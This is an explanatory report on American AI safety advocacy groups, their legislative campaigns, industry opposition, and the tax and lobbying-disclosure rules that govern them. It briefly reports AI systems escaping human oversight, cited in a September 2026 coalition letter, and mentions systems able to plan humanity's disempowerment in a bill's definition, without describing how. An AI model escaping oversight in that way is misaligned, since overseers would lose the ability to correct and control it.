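# AI safety advocacy organizations and their campaigns for legislation

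## What AI safety advocacy groups are and how they arose

An AI safety advocacy organization is a group that works mainly to win laws or government action against severe risks from advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Its staff draft bills, brief legislators, recruit allies, buy advertisements and urge people to contact their representatives. Most of the American groups date from 2023 or later. They are small, and an industry lobby with far more money opposes much of what they want, but they have helped pass laws in California, New York and Illinois that bind the developers of the most capable AI models.

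Encode, one of the older groups, warns that AI could enable bioweapons, hurt children, erode individual liberty or escape human control. Many people who want to regulate AI have other concerns. In *The AI factions*, Gage (2026) sorts American AI politics into six camps. The AI Safety camp believes advanced AI could be catastrophic, while the AI Populists think the problem is who controls the technology. The two camps often support the same bill for different reasons.

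### Where advocacy begins and ends

A former employee of the Center for AI Policy (CAIP), a Washington group that closed in 2025, gives a working definition of advocacy in the essay *And the need for more AIS advocacy work* ("AIS" is AI safety). Advocacy means arguing for a policy and also trying to influence the people who decide on it. In direct advocacy, or lobbying, a group meets policymakers or arranges events for them. In grassroots advocacy, it gets other people to contact policymakers about a particular measure. A research report can be part of advocacy if someone in the same operation takes it to lawmakers.

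By that standard, a research institute is not an advocacy group, because it produces findings and mostly leaves others to press them on legislators. FAR.AI, which does technical research on AI safety, is a borderline case. In September 2026 it signed a joint letter, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), that asked the US Senate for binding safety standards. Signing the letter was advocacy, but FAR.AI's main work is still research.

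Model evaluators test AI systems for dangerous abilities. The best known is METR. ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research*, its entry in a database of tax filings, shows revenue of $13.6 million in 2024 and lists it under a category that covers both research institutes and public policy analysis. The policy label partly fits, because METR's results are used in arguments about regulation and a law requiring outside testing would create demand for its kind of work. But METR's purpose is to test models, and it would still have work to do if no legislature ever took up AI safety.

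Outside groups can be harder to classify than a company's own lobbyists because they may promote the company's cause in the language of its critics. The Alliance for a Better Future launched in March 2026 with a call for strong child safeguards and a video of parents who had lost children, according to The Daily Signal's *Pro Family Tech Coalition Launches to Protect Kids From AI Threats* (2026). Gage nonetheless classes it as a pro-AI group and an ally of Leading the Future, the industry's main election network. A group's allies and the bills it backs are therefore better evidence of its position than its slogans.

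Protest groups rely on public pressure, and many distrust the bargaining that legislation involves. PauseAI US uses both public pressure and lobbying. It has more than 15 local groups that hold information sessions and teach people to contact their representatives, and its lobbying had led to over 100 meetings with federal and state policymakers by 2025, according to *And the need for more AIS advocacy work*. It counts here as an advocacy organization because it wants a specific government action and meets officials to get it.

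### What a frontier AI bill contains and how it becomes law

Most of the bills these groups write concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Lawmakers need a test that a company can apply before a model is finished, when its abilities can't yet be measured. Many lawmakers use a compute threshold, so that a legal duty applies when training a model takes more than a set number of arithmetic operations. California's SB 53, which became law in 2025, sets the threshold at 10^26 operations and imposes its heaviest duties only on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Compute is only a proxy for danger, since better training methods can give a model below the threshold the same abilities as one above it.

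In these bills, catastrophic risk means the risk of mass casualties or very large damage from misuse of an AI system or loss of control over it. The thresholds vary by bill. SB 53 sets the threshold at death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. A safety framework is a developer's written account of how it tests for such risks and what it does about the results.

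After a legislator introduces a bill, the chamber's leaders send it to one or more committees, which may hold hearings, amend it, and vote to send it on. Most bills die in committee without a vote. If a bill gets through, the full chamber votes on it, and the other chamber repeats the process. In the US Senate, ending debate on a contested bill usually takes 60 of 100 votes. Both chambers must pass the same text before it goes to the governor or president, who can sign or veto it. In Congress and in California, two-thirds of each chamber can override a veto, but they rarely do.

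In August 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that would have required safety testing for the most expensive AI models. Governor Gavin Newsom had until September 30 to sign or veto it, according to a Reuters report quoted by Sedona.biz, and he vetoed it.

In Congress, the "sponsor" of a bill is the member who introduces it. In California, the legislator who introduces a bill is its "author", and the "sponsor" is the outside organization that proposes the bill and works for its passage.

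Outside groups matter in this process partly because legislative staff have little time. CAIP's executive director estimated that the average congressional staffer could spend 20 to 30 minutes a year on AI. That is one lobbyist's guess, but it helps explain why a group will spend months on meetings before asking for a vote.

### From open letters to lobbying

Sneha Revanur founded Encode in 2020, at the age of 15, as a network of unpaid students. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and within months AI safety went from a concern of a few researchers and philanthropists to front-page news.

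In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. Elon Musk signed it, and suspicions about motives arose immediately. ITPro Today's *Doomsday to Utopia*, a guide to the camps in the AI debate at the time, records the theory that a pause would help Musk's own AI venture catch up. In May the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research nonprofit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it.

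The difference between the two texts foreshadowed later arguments over strategy. The pause letter made a concrete demand, which no laboratory met. The extinction statement made no specific demand, which is probably why the heads of the companies could sign it. Neither text included draft legislation for lawmakers to vote on.

Organizations that could supply bills appeared the same year. CAIS set up a lobbying arm, the CAIS Action Fund, and CAIP opened in Washington. Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, and the technology entrepreneur Eric Gastfriend founded Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) in late 2023, according to ARI's *Steering AI Policy in the Right Direction*. The AI Policy Network began lobbying Congress in early 2024.

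The Action Fund's revenue rose from about $0.7 million in 2023 to $3.6 million in 2024, according to tax filings republished by the website Siviq. ARI's revenue rose from $0.5 million to $5.2 million over the same period, though $3.1 million of the 2024 figure was still a pledge or grant receivable at the end of that year.

In two years, CAIP's staff held 406 meetings with congressional staffers and drafted an ambitious licensing law, but the organization ran out of money in 2025. In an essay on why it failed, a former employee writes that CAIP hired too quickly, put people in jobs that did not suit them and lacked technical expertise, and that its leaders disagreed about direction until two founding team members left. The author also blames funders for holding advocacy to a higher standard than research, and estimates that AI governance employed at least three researchers for every advocate.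 A former employee has reasons to look for causes outside the organization, but several people familiar with the funding told the author that CAIP's own mistakes explained most of the shortfall, and the essay gives that view more weight than the author first intended.

New groups arrived as CAIP left. The Secure AI Project, led by Nick Beckstead, formerly of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, worked on state bills in California and New York. The Alliance for Secure AI launched in Washington in June 2025 with a six-figure advertising campaign. According to QOSHE's *New AI safety group launches ad buy to build right-left alliance* (2025), its first two advertisements had different messages for different political audiences, and one used a clip of Senator Ted Cruz asking Musk about the odds of killer robots annihilating humanity.

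The former CAIP employee feared that its closure would leave nobody in Washington willing to speak frankly about catastrophe, but that fear looks dated. In the September 2026 letter to senators, 20 organizations wrote that the most advanced AI systems present "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential risks to humanity". The signatories included Consumer Reports and Common Cause, neither of which is an AI safety group. Events had helped persuade the signatories, whose letter cited whistleblowers' accounts and a summer of incidents in which AI systems had escaped human oversight.

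### The main American groups

The table gives the latest known figures. A 501(c)(3) is a charity that may do only limited lobbying, while a 501(c)(4) may lobby without limit.

| Group | Founded | Legal form | Latest known size | Main demand | Main tactic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAIS Action Fund | 2023 | 501(c)(4) | $2.4 million spent, 4 employees (2024) | Security for AI chips, safeguards against misuse | Lobbying on national security grounds |
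| Encode | 2020 | 501(c)(4) | 10 staff (2026) | Safety plans, incident reports, outside audits | State bills and broad coalitions |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation | 2023 | 501(c)(4) | $2.6 million spent, 8 employees (2024) | Binding federal standards | Lobbying Congress, with in-house research |
| Future of Life Institute | 2014 | 501(c)(3) with a 501(c)(4) arm | Very large gift from Vitalik Buterin | Licensing of the most advanced systems | Open letters, policy papers, lobbying |
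| Secure AI Project | Active by 2025 | Nonprofit | Nearly $50,000, jointly with Encode, on lobbying in Nebraska (early 2026) | Public safety plans under state law | Drafting and co-sponsoring state bills |
| The Alliance for Secure AI | 2025 | 501(c)(3) | Six-figure launch campaign (2025) | Safeguards on advanced AI, no block on state laws | Advertising and media |
| PauseAI US | 2023 (PauseAI movement) | Nonprofit | More than 15 local groups (2025) | A treaty to halt the most advanced AI | Local organizing and lobbying |

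Some of these groups can do more than their small payrolls suggest because they also hire outside lobbyists. In 2024, ARI paid outside lobbyists $467,500 and the CAIS Action Fund paid them $501,237, about a fifth of each group's total spending. Staff also move between groups. Nathan Calvin was senior policy counsel at the Action Fund in 2024, when it co-sponsored SB 1047 with Encode, and later became Encode's general counsel.

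The groups differ more in style than in staffing. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund presents itself as defending American leadership in AI as much as guarding against AI's dangers. The Alliance for Secure AI appealed to voters' concerns about their livelihoods, and in March 2026 it launched a website that tracks job losses, according to Wikipedia's article *Alliance for Secure AI*. Encode and the Secure AI Project took their bills to Republican states. The Washington Examiner's *Red-state AI regulation push has links to the Left* (2026) found that both had registered lobbyists in Nebraska, Utah and Tennessee before Republican legislators there introduced similar safety bills. The article treats this as a sign of left-wing influence. Both groups replied that they work with either party, and the Secure AI Project added that much of the interest comes from the legislators themselves.

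### What the groups ask for

Voluntary standards are at the weak end of the range. The Stop Rogue AI Act, a House bill from a Democrat and a Republican, would have a federal agency publish guidelines for deploying AI agents safely. Common Dreams points out that no company would have to follow them.

Transparency laws go a step further by requiring disclosure. SB 53 requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and protects employees who report dangers. New York's RAISE Act requires companies to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. The companies still decide what level of safety is sufficient. In a May 2026 interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi, Revanur conceded that many developers were already writing such frameworks voluntarily. She defended the laws mainly as a way to build state governments' capacity to act quickly if the federal government did not.

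A company disclosing its own conduct may describe it too favorably, and audits address this weakness. Illinois's SB 315 requires third parties to audit the safety practices of frontier developers, and Encode calls it the strongest of the three state laws. An auditor can check whether a company kept its promises, but disclosure laws let the company decide what to promise.

The signatories of the September 2026 letter wanted Congress to close that gap. They asked that government, not the companies, set mandatory and enforceable standards, that independent evaluation be compulsory, and that states stay free to go further. Of the seven groups in the table, all but PauseAI US signed. In *Tell Congress*, Design It For Us, a youth group that also signed, calls for auditors embedded in the companies and regulators with authority to block dangerous models. That idea had reached Congress by the time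 of the letter. The Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* mentions bipartisan legislation that raised the possibility of government intervention to shut down dangerous systems.

Under a licensing system, a company needs the government's approval before it releases a model, whereas under a power to block it may release the model unless the government objects. CAIP's model law would have created a licensing system, along with independent auditors, liability reform and emergency powers. The Future of Life Institute has recommended licensing for the most advanced general-purpose systems, under which the developer would have to prove that a system is fit for release.

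PauseAI US makes the strongest demand, a global treaty banning the development of artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that matches people at most mental work) and of superintelligence until people know how to keep them safe and under control. A bill along these lines followed in September 2026. According to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, it would permanently ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development until a federal regulator had rules in place. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban. The bill (H.R. 10538 and S. 5493) also drew support from outside the AI safety world. *Congress*, a petition by the environmental group Food & Water Watch, urges members of Congress to pass it.

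*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, from Sanders and Casar, defines a system as superintelligent if it matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or if someone could easily modify it to do so. The definition also covers systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Read literally, the first test covers a system that only equals humans at many tasks, so a developer could fairly object that the bill bans far more than the word "superintelligence" suggests.

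The same group may support more than one of these steps. FLI signed the September letter on standards and audits, and it had also organized a public statement in 2025 against building superintelligence. Many advocates treat the weaker laws as a route to the stronger ones. Revanur argues that each state's law makes the next easier to pass, and the sequence from California to Illinois fits that account. Opponents conclude from the same sequence that they should resist the first step.

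### The industry's case

Those opponents have their own organizations. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a long-standing trade group led by Matt Schruers, argues for a single national rulebook. Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025) described a newer group, Build American AI, as an offshoot of the super PAC Leading the Future, with a multimillion-dollar budget for advertisements in favor of federal over state regulation. Companies also lobby for themselves. Spending on AI lobbying reached a record $130 million in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *The Web of Tech Power Fighting to Shape the Future of AI* (2026). That is many times what ARI and the CAIS Action Fund together spent in 2024, though the total covers lobbying on every AI issue, not only opposition to safety rules.

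The industry argues that if AI speeds up medicine, science and ordinary work, a year's delay also harms people, though less visibly than an accident would. It also argues that regulation burdens small companies more. A company worth hundreds of billions of dollars can staff a compliance department, while a start-up must take engineers off its product, so rules meant to restrain the largest developers may protect them from competition. Its third argument is that legislators are writing rules for a technology that changes within months. A former CAIP employee partly accepts this last point, because Congress has historically repealed less than one law per two-year session on average and a bad regime could therefore persist, and proposes writing expiry dates into the law.

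Compute and revenue thresholds address much of the concern that regulation would hurt start-ups, since few start-ups train models using 10^26 operations. The thresholds offer less protection to a small firm that builds on a large developer's model and loses access to it, or gets it late, because of a rule that applies to the large developer.

Another objection concerns competition with China. Bolt (2026) reported in *America's Biggest Tech Companies Just Asked Washington, DC* that in August 2026 leading American AI firms urged Washington to keep the market free and competitive to promote innovation and counter China. American law cannot set the pace of Chinese laboratories, and if it slows only American ones, the most powerful systems may come from developers whom American voters cannot influence, leaving the world with the same risks and worse safeguards. This is a serious objection to a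 unilateral pause, which is why both PauseAI US and the Sanders bill look to international agreements. It is a much weaker objection to requiring developers to publish a safety plan, which takes a large developer little time. CAIP disputed the idea of a race in its own research, whereas the CAIS Action Fund accepts the need to stay ahead and proposes a registry of advanced chips and hardware that stops working in unauthorized countries.

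The industry's most practical argument is for a single national rule. A frontier model is one product sold in every state, but each of the fifty legislatures could define it and its developer's duties differently. OpenAI's *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action* argues that such a patchwork is hard to enforce, confuses consumers and diverts money that developers, especially small ones, would do better to spend on safety. The argument is also democratic, because the legislatures of a few large states can in effect write the rules for people in other states, who did not elect them.

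OpenAI still treats California's disclosure rules, New York's similar law and Illinois's independent checks as the beginnings of a de facto national standard rather than as laws to be scrapped, but it warns against adding much more. ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reported in September that technology companies were urgently warning of AI's potential harm while Washington did little. In November the industry coalition Chamber of Progress also asked the incoming Congress for AI safety standards (Dille, 2026, *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards*).

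The dispute is increasingly about whether a federal law should replace state laws or set a minimum beneath them, rather than whether to regulate at all. The safety groups want a federal minimum, while CCIA wants a single rulebook to replace state laws. Technology companies had by then lost that fight in the Senate and in Connecticut, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). But they had not given up, and Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, found a Utah lawmaker, an industry representative and a privacy advocate still arguing over the question in December.

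## Choosing a legal form and following the funding rules

A new American group must choose a legal form before it can raise much money. The form determines how much the group may lobby, whether it may take part in elections and which donors are likely to support it. Most groups become either a charity under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code or a social welfare organization under section 501(c)(4). Some run a linked pair, with one of each. A few add a super PAC, a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates.

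### What each form allows

| | 501(c)(3) | 501(c)(4) | Super PAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lobbying | Limited | Unlimited | Not its purpose |
| Election campaigning | None | Some, if it is not the main activity | Unlimited, but independent of candidates |
| Tax deduction for donors | Yes | No | No |
| Private foundation money | Yes, if not earmarked for lobbying | Only for charitable work other than lobbying | No |
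| Public list of donors | No | No | Yes |

Charities may not campaign for or against candidates, according to the Joint Committee on Taxation's *Present Law and Background Relating to the Federal Tax Treatment* (2022). A charity can publish a study of AI accidents during an election, but it can't endorse a candidate who promises to prevent them. A 501(c)(4) may campaign, according to the Congressional Research Service (2010), as long as campaigning and any other activity outside its social welfare purpose do not together make up its primary activity. Because the law gives no percentage for "primary", cautious lawyers advise keeping such activity well below half of total spending. The group also owes tax on the smaller of its political spending and its net investment income, so a group with no investments usually owes nothing.

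The deduction matters most to large donors. If a donor saves 35 cents in tax on each deductible dollar, a $100,000 gift costs that donor $65,000 if it goes to a charity and the full $100,000 if it goes to a 501(c)(4).

Charities and 501(c)(4)s file a public annual return, Form 990, with their revenue, spending and top salaries, but they may withhold their donors' names. A super PAC must report its donors to the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which publishes the names of those who give more than $200 in a year. Ordinary political committees, which may give limited sums directly to candidates, use the same reporting form, which covers receipts, payments and debts. A report from ARI PAC (2026), the committee of Americans for Responsible Innovation, covers only the three weeks from May 14 to June 3, 2026. Because reporting periods can be this short, a committee needs someone to keep its books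 almost continuously during an election year.

A 501(c)(4) can also give to a super PAC, which then reports the organization as the donor rather than the people who funded it. This arrangement is legal and common. Public First Action, a 501(c)(4) that favors AI safeguards, works with three PACs, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* calculated that at least $5.5 million had reached those PACs from donors the group had not named.

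### What counts as lobbying

The tax definition of lobbying is narrower than the everyday one. The Rose Foundation's *Public Charities can Lobby* (2021) says lobbying generally means communications intended to influence specific legislation. A charity lobbies directly when it gives its view of a particular bill to a legislator, legislative staff or another official who helps shape the bill. Asking a governor to sign a bill also counts. A charity does grassroots lobbying when it gives the public its view of a bill and encourages people to act, for instance by printing a senator's telephone number.

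Several kinds of work fall outside the definition:

- Nonpartisan analysis may even reach a conclusion about a bill, provided that it sets out the facts fully enough for readers to judge for themselves, the charity does not distribute it only to one side, and it does not directly urge readers to contact legislators.
- Testimony or technical advice does not count if a legislative committee asked for it in writing. An informal invitation from one friendly member is not enough.
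- Discussion of a broad problem, such as whether AI could help someone make a bioweapon, does not count if it avoids the merits of specific legislation.
- Comments to an agency on its regulations do not count, because regulations are not legislation.

Under these exceptions, a charity can train legislative staff in how frontier models work, publish a critique of a bill's compute threshold and answer a committee's written questions without using any of its lobbying allowance. But if the critique ends by asking readers to call their representatives, the cost of publishing it could count as grassroots lobbying.

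Federal regulations treat a treaty as legislation only after the president's representative has begun to negotiate it with other countries. A charity that promotes the general idea of a global treaty on superintelligence, as PauseAI US does, is therefore probably not lobbying. It would be lobbying if it asked people to support the Sanders and Casar bill.

### How much a charity may lobby

By default, lobbying may not be a "substantial part" of a charity's activities, and the law does not define "substantial". The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) considers volunteers' time as well as money. If a charity loses its exemption for lobbying too much, it owes a tax of 5 percent of that year's lobbying spending, and the IRS may impose another 5 percent on managers who approved the spending knowing that the charity would likely lose its exemption.

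Congress had concerns about this test and created an alternative in 1976, according to the Treasury decision that Tax Notes republished. A charity chooses the alternative, known as the 501(h) election, by filing the one-page Form 5768. From then on it has a dollar limit, which depends on its "exempt purpose expenditures", roughly everything it spends on its mission. The rates in the IRS's *Measuring lobbying activity* fall as a charity grows. For a charity that spends $3 million a year, the calculation is:

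| Part of annual spending | Rate | Lobbying allowed |
|---|---|---|
| First $500,000 | 20% | $100,000 |
| Next $500,000 | 15% | $75,000 |
| Next $500,000 | 10% | $50,000 |
| Remaining $1,500,000 | 5% | $75,000 |
| Total: $3,000,000 | | $300,000 |

Grassroots lobbying may make up at most a quarter of the total (Political Law Briefing, 2026), which is $75,000 here. The charity could spend all $300,000 on meetings with legislators, or $225,000 on meetings and $75,000 on advertisements to get voters to call their legislators.

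Under this test, no charity may spend more than $1 million a year on lobbying. A charity reaches this cap when its total spending is $17 million a year, because the formula then allows $225,000 plus 5 percent of $15.5 million, or $1 million. A charity that spends $34 million may therefore devote less than 3 percent to lobbying. Congress has not raised these amounts for inflation since 1976.

Small groups can spend a larger share of their budgets on lobbying, but the dollar amount is still small. PauseAI US, a 501(c)(3), spent $249,000 in 2024, according to Longterm Wiki's *Pauseai Us*. Under the election, that budget would allow $49,800 of lobbying, including up to $12,450 of grassroots lobbying, which looks small for a group that teaches people to contact their representatives. Because the test counts only spending, the salary of an employee who organizes calls about a bill counts toward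 the limit, but the hours unpaid volunteers spend calling Congress do not.

A charity that exceeds its lobbying limit in one year pays a 25 percent tax on the excess. It risks losing its exemption only if its lobbying exceeds the permitted amounts by more than half over four years, as USLegal explains. In an example from the regulations, reproduced by FindLaw, a charity has limits totaling $355,000 over four years and spends $420,000 on lobbying. It exceeds its limits by $20,000, $40,000 and $5,000 in the first three years, so it owes $16,250 in tax. It keeps its exemption because its four-year total is only 18 percent over the limit.

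The election therefore suits most charities that lobby at all. It requires them to separate direct from grassroots spending, so anyone who does both kinds of lobbying has to keep time sheets.

### Why lobbying money is scarce

Private foundations, which usually get their money from one family or company, may not pay for lobbying. A foundation that does owes a tax on what it spends. But there are two ways a foundation may support a public charity that lobbies.

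The simpler way for a foundation to support a charity that lobbies is a general support grant. The charity may spend the money on lobbying, up to its own legal limit, as long as the foundation does not earmark any of it for that purpose. A foundation may also fund a particular project, but the grant may not exceed the project's non-lobbying budget. If a charity plans a $500,000 project on AI incident reporting and budgets $100,000 of it for lobbying, a foundation may give up to $400,000.

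Neither method can fund lobbying by a 501(c)(4). A foundation may give to one only for charitable purposes and under an agreement that rules out lobbying, and it must monitor how the group spends the money. Similar restrictions apply to donor-advised funds, which are accounts from which people recommend grants after taking their tax deduction. A public charity may pay a 501(c)(4) to lobby, but the payment counts against the charity's own lobbying limit.

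A 501(c)(4) must therefore raise most of its lobbying money from people willing to give without a tax deduction, from companies, or from other 501(c)(4)s. Some large funders have created their own 501(c)(4)s. One is the Open Philanthropy Action Fund, the lobbying counterpart of Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), a major funder of AI safety work. Legis1 found two lobbying reports for the fund for the second quarter of 2026, each showing $110,000.

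These rules probably explain part of the imbalance between AI governance researchers and advocates that a former employee of the Center for AI Policy described. A foundation can pay for a research paper with an ordinary grant, but lobbying for a bill on the same subject usually requires money from another source. The rules don't explain all of the imbalance, since many charities lobby less than the rules allow.

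### Running a linked pair

A group can pair a charity, which takes tax-deductible gifts for research and education, with a separate 501(c)(4), which can lobby without limit. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) and the CAIS Action Fund are one such pair. Impala's *Center for AI Safety Inc* describes the charity's work as safety research, training new researchers and promoting safety standards. CAIS had revenue of $10.2 million in 2024 and a budget of $7.2 million. Its major funders included the Silicon Valley Community Foundation and the National Philanthropic Trust, both of which manage donor-advised funds.

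With that budget, CAIS could have spent about $510,000 on lobbying under the 501(h) formula. The Action Fund paid outside lobbyists roughly $500,000 that year, which would have used nearly the whole allowance and left little for CAIS to pay lobbyists of its own. CAIS had almost three times the Action Fund's revenue, which fits the pattern of scarce lobbying money, although a research organization also has costs that a lobbying group does not.

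The two organizations divide their public work in the same way. CAIS publishes research and issued the 2023 statement on extinction risk. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund brings lawmakers together with business leaders, national security experts and engineers. It had two employees of its own in 2023, according to Intellispect, a website that republishes tax filings.

A charity and its affiliated 501(c)(4) may share an office, board members and employees, but they must remain separate organizations with their own bank accounts and accounting records. Employees who work for both record their hours for each, and each organization pays its share of their salaries. If a policy analyst spends three days a week on the charity's research and two on the 501(c)(4)'s lobbying, the 501(c)(4) should pay 40 percent of the salary and a fair portion of the rent. The 501(c)(4) may subsidize the charity,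 but the charity may not quietly subsidize the 501(c)(4)'s lobbying and may not pay for its election work at all.

The charity usually publishes the research, and its affiliated 501(c)(4) publishes endorsements of bills and appeals to call Congress. When the 501(c)(4) attaches such an appeal to a recent study by the charity, the IRS may count the cost of the study as the charity's grassroots lobbying if lobbying was the main reason for producing it. The charity can protect itself by first distributing the study widely for purposes other than lobbying.

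A charity paired with a 501(c)(4) needs two annual returns, two sets of accounts and more legal advice, which can be too much for a staff of five. Encode and Americans for Responsible Innovation are 501(c)(4)s, and Siviq's *Secure AI Project* describes the Secure AI Project as one too. A 501(c)(4) may also do unlimited research, so a new group whose donors will give without a tax deduction gains little from adding a charity. A group that depends on foundations needs the charity first, and can add a 501(c)(4) when its lobbying approaches the limit for charities.

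### Registering to lobby

The federal Lobbying Disclosure Act, which requires some organizations that lobby Congress to register, applies to charities and 501(c)(4)s alike. The Clerk of the House's *Lobbying Disclosure Act Guidance* (2025) defines a lobbyist as someone who is paid to lobby, makes more than one lobbying contact for a client and spends at least 20 percent of the time worked for that client on lobbying over any three-month period. Preparation counts toward the 20 percent. An organization with such an employee must register within 45 days if it spends, or expects to spend, more than $16,000 on lobbying in a quarter. An outside firm must register for each client that pays it more than $3,500 in a quarter. These amounts will next change on January 1, 2029, according to the Clerk of the House's *Notices and Announcements*.

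A person must meet both parts of the definition to count as a lobbyist. The guidance describes a firm with two lawyers working for one client. One spends 15 percent of her time for the client on lobbying and meets officials, while the other spends 25 percent and meets none. Neither is a lobbyist, so the firm does not have to register for that client, however much it earns. A group that spreads its congressional meetings among many employees could avoid registering in the same way.

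Once registered, a group files reports every quarter, and both the group and its lobbyists report certain political contributions twice a year. A 501(c)(4) that lobbies becomes ineligible for federal grants and loans. This matters mainly to groups that hope for government research money, and gives them another reason to keep their research in a charity.

California has lower spending thresholds and covers more kinds of activity. An organization must register as a lobbyist employer if an employee spends at least a third of a calendar month communicating directly with state officials to influence legislation, counting preparation and travel time, according to the Alliance for Justice (2023). A group that only hires an outside lobbying firm doesn't have to register, but it must keep records and file quarterly reports, as Legalfina's *Section § 86100* explains. Ten or more organizations that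 pool money to hire a lobbyist form a lobbying coalition, which has its own duties.

A group without a lobbyist may also have to report. The *Lobbying Rules* of California's Fair Political Practices Commission cover anyone who spends $5,000 or more in a quarter to influence state legislation, for example on an advertisement urging people to contact their legislators about a bill. Federal lobbying reports normally leave out the cost of such advertisements, even ones that name a bill. Spending of the kind that went into the Alliance for Secure AI's 2025 launch campaign, which cost at least $100,000, need not appear in them.

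### How to read a lobbying report

A federal report by Allegiance Strategies (2026), a Virginia public affairs firm, illustrates these rules. The firm filed the report, which covers April to June 2026, on the July 20 deadline. It reported $30,000 in income from its client, the American Security Fund, a nonprofit that advocates AI safety and biosecurity. Firms round to the nearest $10,000, so the true figure is between about $25,000 and $35,000.

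The report names one lobbyist, Tyler Deaton, and lists the House and the Senate as the institutions contacted. It lists no previous government post for Deaton, although lobbyists must disclose senior executive or congressional positions held in the past 20 years. The general subject is science and technology, and the specific issues include more than 20 bills, among them the Chip Security Act and the Advanced AI Security Readiness Act.

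That list does not reliably show what the lobbyist did in those three months. At least seven of the bills have 2023 or 2024 in their titles, and they died when the 118th Congress ended in January 2025. The firm probably copied them from earlier reports. The firm also does not have to state on the form whether its client supports a bill, how much the client spent on each one or which members of Congress the lobbyist met.

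An organization that employs its own lobbyists reports lobbying expenses instead of income. The Alliance for Secure AI Action's *Lobbying Report* (2026) lists three lobbyists, including its chief executive, Brendan Steinhauser. Another, Riki Parikh, previously worked for Senators Mark Warner and Michael Bennet and at the Department of Homeland Security. The bills listed in the report cover subjects ranging from chip security to the effects of AI on jobs.

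In these reports, an organization with its own lobbyists must include what it pays outside firms in its expenses, so adding the firms' income to that figure counts the same money twice. Organizations may also use different accounting methods, so their figures aren't always comparable. Under the lobbying act's definitions, expenses exclude state and grassroots lobbying, but a charity that has made the 501(h) election may report under the tax definitions, which include both. A charity can therefore appear to spend more on lobbying Congress than a 501(c)(4) that does the same work there.

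### Common breaches and how they come to light

Most breaches leave traces in documents that the group or its contractors must file.

| Breach | How it usually comes to light | Possible consequence |
|---|---|---|
| A charity exceeds its 501(h) limit | The lobbying schedule in its annual return | 25% tax on the excess, then loss of exemption |
| A charity backs a candidate | Complaints to the IRS, press reports | Taxes, loss of exemption |
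| A charity pays its 501(c)(4)'s costs | Audits, missing time sheets, returns that show transfers between the two | Taxes, loss of exemption |
| A group fails to register or reports too little federal lobbying | A lobbying firm's report that does not match its client's, letters from congressional officials | Civil fine of up to $200,000, or prison for knowing and corrupt violations |
| A group files incomplete reports in California | Random state audits, which cover 25% of registered organizations | Fines |
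| A super PAC takes money from a barred donor | Its published donor list, complaints to the FEC | Refunds, fines |
| A super PAC coordinates with a candidate | Shared staff or contractors, complaints from watchdogs | FEC investigation, fines |

An honest mistake in a federal lobbying report is usually easy to correct. The Clerk of the House and the Secretary of the Senate request corrections in writing, and a group has 60 days to fix a defective filing before it risks a fine. They cannot prosecute, but the US Attorney's Office in Washington can. In California, a group should expect to be audited eventually, and the FPPC's *Lobbying Manual Chapter 5* tells filers to keep supporting records for five years.

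Election rules are harder to apply because they depend on who really gave the money and who made the decisions. Federal contractors may not give to super PACs. Transformer reported that Perplexity, an AI company with government contracts, had given $100,000 to the pro-industry super PAC Leading the Future through a legally separate entity, Perplex AI. The gift was public because the super PAC had to disclose it. Transformer also reported a watchdog's concern that ties between a New York super PAC and a congressional candidate were close enough to suggest illegal coordination. A donor list cannot settle that question because coordination depends on private conversations that neither side has to report.

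## Choosing a message and building a coalition

Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* describes how AI safety advocates worked for years mostly behind the scenes, in laboratories, government posts and think tanks. Their listeners already knew the field's vocabulary. A group that wants thousands of voters to call their senators needs a message that people can understand without that vocabulary, and the message it chooses affects which allies it can recruit and what kind of law it is likely to get.

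### Six ways to describe the danger

The table gives the usual pattern for the six main framings, though there are plenty of exceptions.

| Framing | Attracts | Tends to repel | Policy it tends to produce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction or loss of control | Researchers, committed volunteers and donors | People who find the danger remote or far-fetched | Treaties, pauses, bans, licensing |
| National security | Republicans, defense and intelligence officials | Advocates of cooperation with China | Chip controls, laboratory security, tests for weapons uses |
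| Child safety | Parents, family-policy groups, legislators of both parties | Civil liberties groups worried about speech and age checks | Limits on chatbots for minors |
| Jobs | Unions, workers, especially Democrats | Business groups, economists who expect new jobs to replace old ones | Reports on layoffs, retraining, taxes on automation |
| Corporate accountability | Consumer groups, populists of left and right | Business-friendly legislators, companies whose support a bill may need | Audits, liability, whistleblower protection |
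| Human control | Religious conservatives and secular liberals | People who expect AI to make better decisions than humans | Shutdown powers, human approval of important decisions |

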